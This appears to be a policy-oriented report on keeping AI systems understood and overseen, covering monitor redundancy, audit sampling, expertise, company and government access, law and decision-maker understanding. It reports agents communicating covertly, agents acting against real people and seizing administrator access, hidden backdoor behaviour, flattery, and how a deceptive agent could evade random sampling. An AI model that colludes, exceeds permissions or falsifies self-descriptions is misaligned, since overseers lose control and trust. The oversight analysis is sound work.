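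Another option is to have several independent models check for faults. If two models each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. However, leading models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same faults. Suppose that 8% of faults are too subtle for either model, and each misses about another 2% for unrelated reasons. Each model still misses about 10%, but both now miss about 8%, so adding the second model helps very little. Models from different companies might share fewer weaknesses. People would also have to stop the models from cooperating, which is a concern because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. Debate avoids part of this problem by rewarding each model for exposing the other's errors, though it still needs a judge who can follow the argument.

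The most promising way out of the regress is to demand explanations that people can test themselves. Anthropic's researchers did this when they checked AI-written descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 against its training data. The regress stops there because a person can read an English question paired with a Russian answer and see what is wrong.

But people can test only a small share of what AI systems tell them. Suppose an agent describes all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, and people test 300 of the descriptions at random. If all 300 pass, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the descriptions are wrong, by the rule of three. That is useful if the errors are accidental and scattered through the list. But an agent that wanted to hide something might falsify only the ten descriptions that would reveal it, and a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.2% chance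 of including any of them. It would be better to test neurons that matter for a particular danger, but people would need to understand the danger well enough to choose the right ones.

AI can take over most of the work of explaining, but we still need people who understand what they are looking at. It is less clear how many we need and what they have to know.

### Do people still need to be able to do the work?

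In his July 2026 essay *Automation Without Understanding*, Park argues that a country still needs people with mathematical training when machines write proofs, and that the United States is losing them. He distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. Machines may produce more and more of the proofs, but only trained people can interpret and challenge them. Training takes years, so a country can't wait until a failure shows that it needs such people. Park compares them to the engineers who understand water chemistry in an automated treatment plant. He also gives evidence that the supply is shrinking. For example, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year.

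Park's best example is the small modular addition network that turns numbers into angles. He points out that researchers could make sense of it only because they already knew Fourier analysis and recognised it in the weights.

One good reply is that an AI system could now recognise the Fourier structure and point it out. A person could then test the claim by predicting the network's answers, which takes much less mathematics than making the discovery. Part of the essay is also out of date. Park argues that formal verification consumes human expertise, citing the attempt that filled gaps in a Lean proof with placeholders and another that succeeded only by assuming two deep results without proof. Four months later, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no such assumptions.

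Park's central point still holds after this reply, but more narrowly. People could trust the Riemann proof because experts had already written and vetted the statement it proves. Similarly, someone has to decide which passages to test a neuron on, which of a million descriptions to examine, and whether a correct answer addresses the right question. The pilots in the simulator could still fly, but they had trouble recognising when an instrument was wrong. People need that kind of judgment to check an AI system's account of itself.

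The essay doesn't establish that this takes a large number of research mathematicians. A smaller group might be enough if its members kept in practice, and many of them would need to be engineers who know how model training goes wrong. Airlines make pilots rehearse failures in simulators because ordinary flights no longer give them that experience. An AI company could plant faults in small models and have its engineers find them without AI, then repeat the exercise with AI and compare the results. The company would learn whether its engineers can still find a fault without help and how often the AI misleads them, but the engineers would have less time to build the next model.

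## Are companies or governments better placed to keep their systems understood?

People can check an AI system's account of itself only if they have access to the system and know enough to choose good tests. Companies that train frontier models have a large advantage in both access and knowledge, because they have the weights and training records and employ most of the specialists. Governments can delay their own projects without losing customers, and with the right laws they can demand evidence from a company or order it to stop. But many governments use models that others trained, and they may know much less about them than the suppliers do.

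| | A company that trains its own models | A government that runs AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training records | Has both | Has both only if it trained the model or secured them by contract |
| Expert staff | Employs most of the people who have trained frontier models | Usually pays less, but can attract good testers |
| Pressure to release | Customers, investors and competitors | Elections, budgets and rival states |
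| Secrecy | Protects commercial secrets | Protects suppliers' secrets and national security |
| Outside review | Mostly by invitation | Legislatures, auditors and courts, which may not see classified work |
| Power to stop | Can switch off any model it hosts | Can stop its own use, and other people's if the law allows |

### Staff and the pressure to release

Lower pay has not stopped the British government from hiring good people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, with attracting leading technical staff and finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. So a government can employ people who are good at noticing faults, but to find the cause of a fault, they might also need the training records and the means to train variants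 of the model, which companies usually keep.

Companies have the knowledge, but some of their staff doubt that they act on it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

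Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Two departures also can't show what most employees think. But Robinson's departure matters particularly for how well OpenAI understands its systems, because the person in charge of safety reports learns which results were doubtful, and a successor may not find that in the published text.

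Governments have had problems with AI agents too. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could achieve with them.

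AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A public body with no product to sell can pause work like this more easily than a company can. But all three changes affect only how AISI tests the models. Companies trained those models, so AISI could not look for the cause in the training data or correct the weights.

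### What outside investigators can see

Outsiders mostly need an invitation to examine a company's systems, and the terms vary widely. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

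METR's later assessment of Anthropic went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it.

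METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and a safety advocate might accept it, since describing how to speed up AI research could make the whole industry move faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence each reason would justify removing.

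METR did see the evidence, however, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as the company's. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

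OpenAI set much tighter terms after the Hugging Face attack. The three outside researchers had 18 working days between them, compared with the equivalent of more than 130 at Anthropic. They could examine only what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and had to keep to seven agreed questions. But OpenAI let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nothing obliged the company to let them in.

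Those limits excluded a serious part of the incident. OpenAI reported that its agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The investigators' scope did not cover what the agents did next, and Platformer found little about it in the company's account. An invited investigator also has a reason to be tactful, because the company decides whom to invite after the next incident. There is no evidence that this changed METR's conclusions, but a reviewer with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

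In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported that the heads of frontier companies had committed to a more regular arrangement in which independent evaluators would get much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees. GovAI recommends that the evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They would assess, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned.

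*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditors who see more technical information can give better assurance but also create more security risk. An evaluator who took away a copy of the weights could run almost any experiment, but the weights could then be stolen from two places instead of one. Companies reduce this risk by having evaluators work on their premises or by using their own auditors, who are less independent.

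### Governments that train, adapt or rent a model

A government's position depends mostly on how it gets its model.

| How the government gets the model | What it can inspect | What it can repair | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own | The weights, the data and the training history | Can correct the data and train again | Keeps running the model while it has working computers and staff |
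| Adapts an open-weight model | The weights and its own further training, but often not the original data | Can fine-tune the model, but can't repeat the original training | Keeps running its copy, without new versions |
| Rents a service | The outputs and whatever the supplier discloses | Can change its instructions and the software around the model | Loses the model when its access ends |

Switzerland comes closest to full access. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods, the means to reconstruct the training data, and copies of the model saved during training. If Apertus repeated a false claim about Swiss law, researchers could search the data for the claim, check the saved copies to see when the model learned it,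 and retrain the model without the faulty documents.

The Swiss can therefore attempt every step of maintenance without asking a supplier. But complete records of a model don't explain how it works, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows. Apertus is also well behind the best commercial models, so a ministry that chose it would accept a less capable model in exchange for access. Switzerland also still depends partly on the American company Nvidia, which supplied chips for the supercomputer that trained the model.

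A national model may also belong to a private developer. A company developed India's Chariot-1 models under a government programme. Officials can inspect such a model's weights and training records only if the contract allows it, and repairing the model also requires staff who know how.

Singapore has both trained its own models and adapted existing ones. Its SEA-LION programme, which is meant to serve the languages of Southeast Asia, began with small models trained from scratch. Later versions started from larger open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This gave Singapore more capable models for less money, and it also lets Singapore benefit from other people's research. For example, one version starts from Qwen3-32B, the model whose neurons Cammarata audited.

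Alibaba has not published the data it used to train Qwen. If a fault came from that data, Singapore's engineers would have to look for it in the weights, and the *Ghost Hunt* experiments show how hard it can be to deal with a hidden behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. Singapore is less exposed to a supplier's withdrawal, because it could keep using the copies it has and build the next version on another company's model, as it has done before. It would then have to repeat its tests, because what engineers had learned about the old model might not hold for the new one.

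Estonia chose to rent a model through its AI Leap programme, which began in the 2025–26 school year and arranged for secondary school students to use a version of ChatGPT. Renting lets a small country use a frontier model without owning a supercomputer, and OpenAI has far more engineers to repair faults than an education ministry could hire. But the ministry can't examine the weights, and it depends on the supplier to recognise a problem. If an update made a tutoring model as flattering as GPT-4o became, teachers could complain and the ministry could stop using it, but only the supplier could correct the model.

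Schools could go back to teaching without the service, so suddenly losing it would do limited harm. A tax office that had replaced its staff with the same service would be much worse off. Like the hospital that sorts its messages with a model, it would need a tested replacement, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model, and staff who can still do the essential work. These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful while the government doesn't need them.

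### A military case

The United States had a dispute of this kind over models on its military's classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

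Here the customer ended the relationship, but the six months suggest that the military could not simply switch the models off. Anthropic could set terms for the use of its model, and the government could exclude the company from federal work. But excluding a supplier does not give officials the knowledge to repair or replace what it supplied.

Secrecy leaves most of the important questions here unanswered. The public does not know all the tasks Claude performed, what military engineers could inspect, how well staff could do the work without it, or how thoroughly anyone tested the replacements on the same tasks. The department may have understood the system better or worse than outsiders assume. Cleared officials and some members of Congress may know, but independent researchers can't check their judgment as they could check a claim about Apertus.

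Some of this secrecy is necessary, since an enemy could exploit a published list of a military system's faults. But secrecy also means that fewer people look for those faults. A government could allow a separate team with security clearance to test the system and report to someone other than the commander who wants to use it. That would give the military some outside review, though the public would still have to trust the result.

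### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits, so that the people who oversee them can properly understand their relevant capacities and limits. Overseers must also be able to spot anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

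This duty requires only partial understanding. A recruiter who oversees a ranking system might need to know that it tends to undervalue people with career breaks, but not which neurons are responsible. This standard is sensible for everyday use, but overseers will mostly learn about limits the developer has already found, so it offers little protection against a fault nobody has noticed.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separately, makers of general-purpose models must already give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what they can and can't do.

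The Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but not to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its legal duty to understand AI systems therefore does not cover these systems, which also receive the least outside review.

Britain relies on companies to cooperate. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear during development, before release. The institute proposes to work with companies on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements. It could not do so on its own, since, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it can't even compel a company to share a model.

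A committee of British MPs wants more than this. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no power to halt a model's deployment and too little protection for whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers would also help people understand the systems, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a reassuring report left something out.

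The American federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also issued voluntary guidance in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls without being told to. These include keeping and analysing evidence, strengthening containment before restarting the agents, and notifying the government. If developers followed the practices, investigators of the next incident would have better records, but the company would still decide whether outsiders could read them.

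### Can the person who approves a system show that they understand it?

An official or executive who approves an AI system seldom reads more than a summary of the evidence. Safety cases used to offer some reassurance because engineers had to understand a system to write one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can no longer be assumed. AI can now produce a coherent case that nobody has fully understood, and people under pressure to release a system have less time to examine it.

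Their method, which they published in August, requires the decision-maker to understand four things:

1. The safety justification, meaning the claims, the argument and the evidence that the system is safe enough.
2. The system in its context, including the people and equipment it can affect.
3. The decision, including its purpose and what would follow if it were wrong.
4. The choice of that decision over the alternatives. A company that wants to write software faster could train its programmers better, for example, instead of buying an AI agent.

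The decision-maker has to show that they can *explain* each of these in their own words, *reason* from the evidence to the conclusion, *predict* what would happen if an assumption changed, *challenge* it with plausible objections, and *revise* it when part of it fails. Someone who has only memorised a briefing might manage the first but would struggle with the others.

Nobody can do this for every detail, so the method lets decision-makers rely on other people if they explain why the trust is justified. They also record what they don't understand, noting how much they grasp of each gap and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not make the decision.

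### Applying the method to a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers.

They began with a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp could not rely on it because the argument depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

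A government that rents or adapts a model can have the same problem, since the supplier's assurances may depend on monitoring that the government doesn't have. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as makers of car and railway components already do.

The team then added safeguards that did not depend on the model behaving as intended. RobotCorp would check the agent's code before adding it to a product, and physical controls on the robots would limit the damage from anything it missed. If anyone changed the model version, the software around it or its permissions, the agent could not add code until RobotCorp had retested it. However, switching off the agent would not remove faulty code from robots that customers already had, so the company might have to recall them.

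The record of gaps included these entries:

| What the decision-maker had to understand | How much they grasped | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Only its role | No |
| How well the oversight controls work | Only their role | Yes |
| Where the safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from | Not at all | Yes |

The first entry is reasonable if the safeguards work whatever happens inside the model, as the gate for the power grid does. It would be a mistake if the safeguards depended on tests that the model could recognise. The third entry is more embarrassing because nobody had derived the target, so a chief executive who approved the agent for meeting it would have been relying on a number with no known basis.

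The team did not approve the agent. Instead, they asked whether RobotCorp should keep paying for better controls and more evidence, a decision it could reverse at little risk to anyone. This is the best argument for the method so far, because looking for gaps led the team to change both the system and the question. The team was not fully ready to make even this smaller decision, since they recorded that it also depended on things they did not understand.

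They also designed tests for the decision-maker. In one, an expert secretly prepares six changes, such as halving the number of people available for oversight. The decision-maker predicts in writing which safety claims each change would weaken, and must get at least five right or give good reasons for the answers. In another, an expert plants two or three errors in a convincing analysis, and the decision-maker must find them all.

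Barrett and colleagues have not tried these tests on real decision-makers, or even on the team. Nobody knows whether a busy executive would agree to take them, or whether people who pass make better decisions. The decision-maker or the project team would mark some of the planned tests, and either may want the result to be a pass. The written statements did lead team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves, which is modest evidence that the statements are useful.

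People in large organisations often trust an AI system because a colleague does. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the company trained the model, its safety engineers can open the training records and run a new experiment. If a ministry rents the model, those engineers work for the supplier, so the ministry needs a contract that lets its own experts question them.
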